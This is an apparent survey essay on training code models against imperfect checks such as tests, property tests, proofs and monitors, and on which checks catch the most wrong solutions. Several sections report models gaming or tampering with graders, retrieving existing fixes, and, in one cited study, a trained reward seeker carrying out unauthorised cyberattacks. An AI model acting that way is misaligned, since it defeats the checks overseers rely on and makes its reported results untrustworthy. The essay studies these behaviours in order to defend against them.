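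GRPO, a common training procedure, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the distinct-numbers function and the three visible tests decide the reward. Three attempts return `sorted(set(xs))`, two return `list(set(xs))` and three crash. The average reward is 5/8, so each passing attempt scores 3/8 above average and becomes more likely, while each crash becomes less likely. Training reinforces each attempt that never sorts as strongly as each correct one. If only the two attempts with `list(set(xs))` had passed, training would have reinforced only the wrong program. If all eight had passed, none would have scored above average and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

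### Random errors and repeated errors

Some studies imitate a faulty check by flipping its verdicts at random. Write *a* for the chance that the check accepts a wrong solution and *b* for the chance that it rejects a right one. A right solution then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, a difference of

1 − *a* − *b*.

As long as a checker passes correct solutions more often than wrong ones, correct solutions earn more on average and the model should still improve, only more slowly. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment that flipped the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which shrinks the difference in pass rates from 1 to 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% with correct verdicts. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were flipped, so the difference in pass rates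 is only a rough guide.

A weak test makes the same error every time, such as accepting `list(set(xs))`, so a model can learn to rely on that error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with repeated ones by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a perfect check, and adding errors to that check. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did repeated rejections of correct answers. When the check rejected correct answers in one format, the models stopped using that format.

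Repeatedly accepting wrong answers did lasting damage to the models. When the check accepted answers close to the right one, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50 and the models stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text that ended in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that it then got 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct check.

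The check's initial error rate didn't predict the result of training. A check that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only stalled training.

Training against a check that accepts some wrong programs need not increase their share of accepted programs. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 40% of attempts, a wrong program that passes the check in 10%, and a program that fails in the other 50%. Both kinds of passing program earn the same reward, so assume that each round of training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio of correct to wrong passing programs then stays at four to one. Once the failures have disappeared, the model is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, the same split as among accepted programs at the start.

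This treats each task separately, but a real model learns habits that carry over between tasks. If a shortcut passes on nearly every task and honest work passes only on the easy ones, the shortcut earns more reward and should spread. We would therefore expect errors specific to one task to spread little, and a shortcut that works everywhere to spread quickly.

### Training on weak tests

In the audit, Rajan counted the tasks on which a wrong patch can pass and proposed training models on repaired and unrepaired tests as the next step. Zhang (2026) ran that experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short beginner programming problems. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

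Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. In one version, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, Zhang replaced these with the extra tests that EvalPlus provides for the same tasks, about 105 per task. Everything else was identical, and Zhang ran each version with five random seeds.

The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. Zhang then scored both models with extra tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The model trained on the stronger tests was 0.20 points ahead, and the upper confidence bound on that lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

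About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 failing programs and verified 47.57% as wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, or hit some other problem such as a time limit. About 7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong, half the share that the extra tests suggested. The audit was exploratory. Its first set of rules classed 68.84% of the failing programs as wrong, and that share fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

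The share of rewarded programs that were wrong barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, counting every program that failed the extra tests as wrong. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in either, although the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points in one of them.

The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang sampled these models on 11 of the most persistent errors, and on 9 of them the wrong output made up at least as large a share of false accepts before training as after. On the largest source of errors, the 55 programs verified as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. This fits the calculation above, in which training makes passing programs more common without changing the mix among them.

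The result is limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Training raised their scores on new tasks by only about two points, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, where the false accepts would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks where this fraction was above zero, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false accepts, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false accepts.

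### Training on tasks whose answers can be found

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's June 2026 report, describes a very different outcome. The team trained an internal version of Qwen-Turbo on tasks built from GitHub pull requests, where an agent can run commands and sometimes reach the internet. Before training, they removed later commits from the project histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it.

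Those precautions removed much of the benefit of gaming. The model fitted its code to the visible tests in 30% of its attempts, and those attempts passed 52% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. But in the 4% of attempts where it retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time.

The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt and looks for risky patterns, such as a search for the original pull request. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined new attempts and the team added any recurring shortcut to the list. *The Verification Horizon* reports these averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

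| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no match ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a match ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Any match, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The third row, the pass rate, is the sum of the first two. With monitoring, the pass rate fell by almost 8 points, but the clean rate, which counts only passes without a flagged shortcut, rose by 20.

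"Hacked" here describes how the model got its solution. A copied fix is usually correct, so 28.57% is not the share of solutions that were wrong. A "clean" solution can contain an honest error that weak tests missed. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the score, so a model that found a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. The regular updates reduce that risk, but a separate judge would have been more convincing.

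The monitor accounts for the result in the table, which compares only training with the monitor and training without it. The report's introduction also credits a quality filter, which removes tasks whose instructions are unclear or don't match their tests. The team tested that filter separately, on another version of the model, where it improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro and made little difference on Verified.

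Without the monitor, gaming grew. The pass rate stayed high, but the clean rate fell sharply late in training. Looking up a solution works on many unrelated tasks, so the habit can be expected to spread.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task where both the reward and the correctness of the answer are easy to measure. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that checks its answer. The reward depends on that file, while the researchers separately calculate whether the expression is right.

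When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to game the check. The other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then took the models that had not gamed the check and trained them on 15,599 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept only examples that passed the check, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates of 80–90%, and their rate of real solutions fell. Llama-3.1-8B's gaming rate stayed near zero. Cheating examples that a check wrongly accepts can therefore lead to gaming during later reinforcement learning, and whether a model games a check depends on its earlier training as well as the check.

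The habit also transferred to other tasks. On HumanEval, a model judge classified 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as gaming before any of this training and 38% after it. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so these figures are rough.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, all of which brought gaming below 20%. A strict warning in the prompt also brought the rate of real solutions down to zero. Reducing the reward whenever the model had tampered with the files worked better. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, keeping gaming near zero while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This filtering needs an exact check, but the check runs only once, on a fixed set of examples, so it could be much slower than one used during reinforcement learning.

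### What laboratories report

Microsoft researchers trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters over five rounds (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *FrogNano*). For each round, another model wrote about 300 new tasks with hidden tests and adjusted most of them until the agent succeeded in about half of its attempts. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% after the first round to 61.5% after the last.

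An automatic filter flagged 21.3% of the final agent's attempts as suspicious, and a majority vote of three model judges confirmed 2.5% as attempts to game the check. The confirmed rate stayed at or below 3% after every round. Most of the confirmed cases were attempts to weaken the tests, and none succeeded, because the grader restored the original tests before running them.

That count leaves out honest errors. Only 28–38% of the requirements stated in the training tasks had a matching test, so the agent probably earned rewards for some incomplete solutions. The agent still improved, which fits Zhang's finding that weak tests need not stop a model from learning. But SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests, so part of the gain could come from wrong solutions that pass them.

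Restoring the tests works only against known kinds of tampering. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of MiMo, a family of Chinese models, saw a tendency toward gaming in early experiments and had an agent attack the training tasks before using them. The agent found many weaknesses that they had not observed during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

The clearest before-and-after comparison, in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tested models that had already been trained. Protecting the grader and restricting file access, among other changes, cut successful gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, and the models completed about as many tasks (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The experiment didn't include training against the protected version, so it can't show whether the lower rate would last under training.

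Leaving such weaknesses open may cause problems beyond wrong code. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports on a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus that was deliberately trained on 80 environments known to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, although it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

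### Does any fixed check survive a stronger solver?

If a check accepts no wrong solutions, a more capable model can't find a wrong one that passes. Requiring a proof that `distinct` meets the right formal specification is such a check, and training against it could only make the model better at writing correct programs and proofs. The Qwen Team's conclusion that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable is therefore false if taken literally. Their report also cites Rice's theorem, which doesn't limit checks that demand a proof.

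The claim is much more plausible for tests and model judges, which accept some wrong solutions. A stronger solver can find gaps that a weaker one missed. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model had to find a general rule, but the check tested only the rule's answers. From about step 250, models increasingly listed the answers one by one instead of giving a rule, and their rewards diverged from their real performance. A check that also tested the rule on a logically equivalent problem kept that gap near zero. Developers can therefore sometimes replace a failing check with a better one that stays fixed, at least for the length of one experiment.

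The Qwen team kept updating its monitor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed one would hold. Zhang's checks were fixed, but the models hardly became more capable. A long period without gaming during training doesn't prove that a check is safe. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the model tried to tamper with its grader, failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded in tampering. It ended up gaming the grader 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

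A better experiment would hold one strong check fixed and test it against increasingly capable solvers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) does part of this. It freezes its strengthened checks, then has GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attack them without access to the history of earlier attacks. Training those models against the frozen checks would be a harder test.

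Zhang's experiment and the Qwen report had opposite outcomes, but in both, the pass rate overstated what the model could do, and the researchers noticed only because they had a second measure that the reward didn't include. Closing the gap lowered both pass rates by about 8 points, so a developer who judged the change by the pass rate alone would have rejected it.

Zhang's models made scattered mistakes that they had also made before training, while Qwen's agent had a shortcut that worked across many tasks. In some SpecBench runs, agents widened the gap between visible and hidden test scores through search alone, without any training.

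Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a check's errors on the model's own output at the start and end of training. A developer can do this on a sample of attempts, using tests or reviewers too slow to run on every one. Repeating the measurement seems worthwhile even when the check hasn't changed, because in Zhang's experiment the programs written during training exposed false accepts on 74 tasks that the audit of the untrained model had marked as clean.

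## Which check removes the most wrong solutions for its cost?

None of the studies so far ran all four methods on the same set of solutions. A few studies from 2026 ran two or more kinds of check on the same code, and in those, where the expected answers came from mattered more than the kind of check.

### Several checks on the same code

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, compared ways of writing tests for eight small Python tasks. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs from short descriptions that left out some edge cases. One task was a function that limits a number to a range, and the description didn't explain what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. A hand-written test suite that no model saw showed that 30 of the 48 programs were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests in several ways. The last column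 below assumes that the tests passed all 18 correct programs:

| Tests | Faulty programs caught, of 30 | Wrong share among passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 0 | 63% |
| Twice as many ordinary tests | 3 | 60% |
| Tests of invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 40% |
| Properties checked on random inputs | 28 | 10% |
| One test for each rule of the full specification | 30 | 0% |

The model wrote the properties from only the short description, and random inputs made up for much of the missing detail. But 2 of its 15 sets of properties rejected the reference solution because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which the specification allows. The edge-case tests also rejected correct code, in 33% of checks on three other tasks, while the tests written from the rules never did.

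The comparison favours the rule-based tests because the rules covered the missing edge cases, and the models that wrote the programs never saw the rules. In a loop, it would make sense to give the solver the rules too. The researchers found no bugs in 45 programs for eight other tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, so better tests had nothing to catch.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) compared hidden tests with proofs on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They wrote a formal specification of the changed code for each task. They didn't verify the existing functions that this code calls, but stated what each one does as an axiom and tested the axiom by running the function on many inputs. In one task, which was to fix a Matplotlib bug that cut off part of a histogram, the specification requires each side of the box around the plot to touch the outermost point on that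 side.

Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. Model auditors then searched for a test that the model's patch failed and the reference patch passed. They found none on 58.2% of the tasks, so they overturned 31.5% of the passing patches (the paper says "a quarter"). PatchDiff found 29.6% with a similar method. Harmless differences in behavior between the model's patches and the reference patches probably inflate both figures.

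An agent given the correct formal specification passed the hidden tests on 95.1% of the tasks and proved its solution on 94.2%. The specification added 10 points compared with no specification, and about 7 points compared with knowing only which functions to change. An agent that wrote its own specification did no better than one without any. Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from the issue alone passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered too few of the functions that the fix had to change.

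In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. The Dafny verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of these had no postcondition, so there was nothing to prove about their results. At least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) failed a stronger test suite.

The researchers' own system requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The specification, the translation or the tests may have been at fault.

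### The four methods side by side

The table gives the best measured result for each method:

| Method | What it needs | Who pays, and when | Best measured cut in wrong passes | Correct solutions rejected | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Trusted answers that the solver can't see | The tester, before the loop and again as tests leak | Wrong share from 10% to 5% (*EvilGenie*) | 2 of 63 legitimate attempts | The hidden tests have the same gaps as the visible ones |
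| Tests strengthened with mutants | A reference solution | The tester, once, before the loop | Wrong programs that pass from 14.3% to 3.7% (*CodeHacker*) | Under 0.25 points more than before | Tests require details that only the reference has |
| Property-based tests | General statements and an input generator | The tester before the loop, then machine time for each candidate | No direct measurement; nearest is a wrong share from 28% to 16% among programs that ran without an error (*PGS*) | None seen in *PGS*; false alarms on 15–27% of tasks in *SpecGuardBench* | The generator leaves out the inputs that fail |
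| Formal specification and proof | A specification in logic and a proof of each solution | The specification's author before the loop, then model fees for each candidate | No direct measurement; 11–15% of verified programs failed hidden tests (Vempaty and colleagues) | No direct measurement; with a correct specification, about 1% of patches that passed the tests lacked an accepted proof (Ma and colleagues) | The specification asks for the wrong thing |

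We can't rank the methods by these percentages because their denominators differ. *EvilGenie* reports the share of passing solutions that are bad, and *CodeHacker* reports the share of wrong programs that pass. The solutions they tested differ even more. *CodeHacker*'s figure apparently comes from the same programs that its models had attacked, and *EvilGenie*'s is based on seven bad solutions.

The costs are also hard to compare, since they include reviewers' hours, model fees and machine time. *The Verification Horizon* argues that most checks have only two of three qualities: ease of scaling, resistance to being fooled, and broad coverage of what people want. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what people want. Model judges cover more but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers have broad coverage and are hard to fool, but they don't scale.

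Still, if a trusted reference solution exists, the evidence tentatively favors tests strengthened with mutants as the way to remove the most wrong solutions for the effort, because the tester builds them once and can check them against the reference. Without a reference, property-based tests look better, because they don't need a list of expected answers. Proofs can remove the most wrong solutions overall, but only if somebody can write and check the right specification.

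### What two checks achieve together

Suppose two checks each pass 20% of wrong solutions. If their errors are independent, the second check passes a fifth of the wrong solutions that got through the first, so 4% pass both. If both checks miss the same solutions, 20% pass both and the second check removes no additional wrong solutions.

Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose two checks each pass 20% of wrong solutions, and 10% of wrong solutions pass both because they follow a misreading of the task that the checks share. If the checks' other errors are independent, about 1% of wrong solutions also pass both by chance, for a total of 11%. Adding a third check with the same misreading and pass rate only lowers this to about 10%.

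On a hard task, this makes a large difference. Here are the results for 100 candidates, of which 10 are correct:

| Checks | Wrong solutions that pass | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 | 64% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 3.6 | 26% |
| Two checks that share a misreading | 10 | 50% |
| Three checks that share a misreading | 9.1 | 48% |

Combining checks can also increase false rejects. Two checks that each reject 5% of correct solutions reject 5% together if they reject the same ones, 9.75% if their errors are independent, and at most 10%. Independent checks catch more wrong solutions than overlapping ones but also reject more correct ones. The loss is usually worth it. With two independent checks, losing 10% of the correct solutions would raise the wrong share in the table only from 26% to 29%.

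### Why checks share errors

Suppose a model misreads the distinct-numbers task as asking for the numbers that occur only once, as in the earlier example. If its program, hidden tests, property and formal specification all follow that reading, the wrong program passes every check, and the proof that it meets the specification is valid.

Models also copy errors from code they have already written. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and kept the hardest one to detect for each task. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't close the gap.

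The models seemed to take the expected answers mainly from the code. Once a model could see the program, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that when models wrote formal specifications for correct C programs, adding the task description didn't make the specifications more likely to pass the verifier.

Starting a new conversation without the code is an easy remedy, but the tests still missed about three-quarters of these hard faults. Using a different model may also help, although programs from different models tend to fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems and simulated a majority vote among the programs. Voting among five programs raised average reliability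 from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt or programming language mattered much less than changing the model.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents wrote the programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

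Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one would have remained. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, probably because of the shared mistake.

Restating the requirements in another form may expose some errors. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid (2026) had a model translate a library's documentation into Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and derive tests from the result. These tests found a bug that tests written directly from the same documentation missed in all three runs. That is only one bug, however, and a model can misread the documentation as easily when writing Alloy as when writing tests.

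### A separate verifier

Standards for safety-critical software have long required somebody other than the developer to verify it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, proposed in October 2026 that software built by agents should follow the same rule. Their process has five steps:

1. A person approves a *verification contract*, which lists what the software must demonstrate and what evidence is needed. One example is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document.
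2. A verifier agent in a fresh context writes tests and properties from the specification, without seeing the program. It can't change them later.
3. The verifier then reads the program and adds more tests, including some aimed at mutants that survived.
4. The builder receives the inputs that failed and the requirements they violate, but never the tests.
5. A report lists what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what it couldn't test. A person decides whether to release the software.

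Sion and April tested only the middle three steps, on three small web-style services with 46 planted faults and five runs per service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both builder and verifier. The builder's own tests found 85.1% of the faults. The fresh verifier found 95.4% and used about 126,000 extra tokens per service.

The two rounds of tests missed many of the same faults. Across the five runs there were 230 chances to catch a fault. The tests written before the verifier saw the program missed 17, and the later ones missed 37. If these misses were independent, we would expect the two rounds to share about 3, but they shared 10. Five of those 10 were the same fault in an equipment-loan service, which the verifier missed in both rounds of every run.

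Using GPT-5.5 as the verifier brought no benefit over the builder's own tests. The study used only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The builder also never wrote a faulty program, so the study couldn't measure how well a separate verifier catches a builder's misreading of the task, which is the main reason to use one.

The verifier's separate tests also blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. The tests initially blocked 14 of the 15, because the researchers' software ran some of them incorrectly. In one run, the builder identified this problem and refused to change its code. A loop should therefore let the solver dispute a failed test, with a person or another model deciding whether the test is correct.

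### In what order should the checks run?

If the solver gets no feedback, the order of the checks changes their cost but not which solutions pass all of them. Suppose check A costs *c*<sub>A</sub> per candidate and passes a fraction *p*<sub>A</sub>. Running A before B then costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> per candidate. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that A should run first if

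*c*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) < *c*<sub>B</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>).

The check with the lowest cost per rejected candidate should run first, assuming that a check rejects the same fraction wherever it runs in the sequence. A property test that costs one cent and rejects 40% of candidates costs 2.5 cents per rejection. A proof attempt that costs $5 and rejects 60% costs $8.33 per rejection, so the property test should run first. Hidden tests should run last even if they are cheap, because every result reveals information about them.

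### A small utility function

For the function that limits a number to a range, the programmer should first write down the rules, including an error when the limits are reversed. The solver and a separate model session both get these rules, and the separate session writes the properties and one test per rule. Haeri and Ghelichi put the model fees for writing tests and repairing the code at $6–7 per thousand tasks, so the programmer's few minutes are worth more than the fees.

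The loop should run the visible tests first and then the property tests, saving the longest run of random inputs for the program it is about to accept. The generator should draw the two limits independently, so that about half of the inputs have them reversed. Hidden tests would add little because the random inputs are already new each time. Mutation testing can be one quick trial in which the programmer removes the check for reversed limits and confirms that a test fails.

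A proof makes sense if many other programs will use the function. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together verified 98.2% of 110 small Dafny programs, in two attempts on average. The test suites for those programs exposed every faulty specification, so it's worth running the visible tests against the specification before attempting a proof.

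### A fix in a large codebase

For a bug like Matplotlib's cut-off histogram, the loop should first run the project's whole test suite, which catches some patches that SWE-bench's official grader passes. It should then run tests for the issue itself. A separate session should write these tests before any patch exists, and they must fail on the old code.

The fix has no reference solution, but the old program can serve as one for behavior the fix shouldn't change. The loop can generate random histograms of other kinds and compare the output before and after the patch. It can then undo parts of the patch one at a time. If no test fails with a part undone, that part is either unnecessary or untested.

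Where the documentation describes the behaviour clearly, property-based tests are worth their cost of about $2.20 per feature and the time it takes to connect them to the program. For compilers and PostgreSQL, Naziri and colleagues found that existing specialised fuzzers covered more code than an agent's property tests. They suggest using the fuzzers to produce inputs and a model to write the properties.

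A proof isn't yet worth the effort for this kind of task. Ma and colleagues needed the reference patch and the hidden tests to build their specifications, and agents didn't benefit from writing their own. Of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 couldn't be given a useful specification, mostly because they only renamed or moved code and so had no behaviour to specify.

Finally, a person should read the patch, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. No study has measured how many wrong patches this whole sequence would remove.

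### A cryptographic routine

Cryptographic code is the best case for a proof, because a public standard already defines the right output and a rare error can be serious. Suppose a multiplication routine fails on one input in 2<sup>60</sup>. Running a million random tests per second for a year would have about a 1 in 37,000 chance of finding the fault, but an attacker who reads the code could find it much faster.

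Testers should first test the specification. The faulty decompression function in the ML-KEM specification has at most 2,048 possible inputs for each setting, so a tester can check its output for every input against the formula in the standard. This takes less than a second and would have exposed the mistake. An expert should then approve the specification and lock it.

Each candidate should next run on published test values and on random inputs. For an encryption routine, decrypting an encrypted message should return the original, and the routine's output should match that of another implementation. Only the candidates that pass need a proof, which for a small program now takes far less work than the 25 person-years that seL4 took. The build must also confirm that the verifier checked every proof, because the ML-KEM project's settings caused it to skip some.

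The proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through the routine's running time, or the unverified code around it, where Kobeissi found most of the vulnerabilities. So the last steps are to test the whole library and measure whether its running time depends on the secret key.
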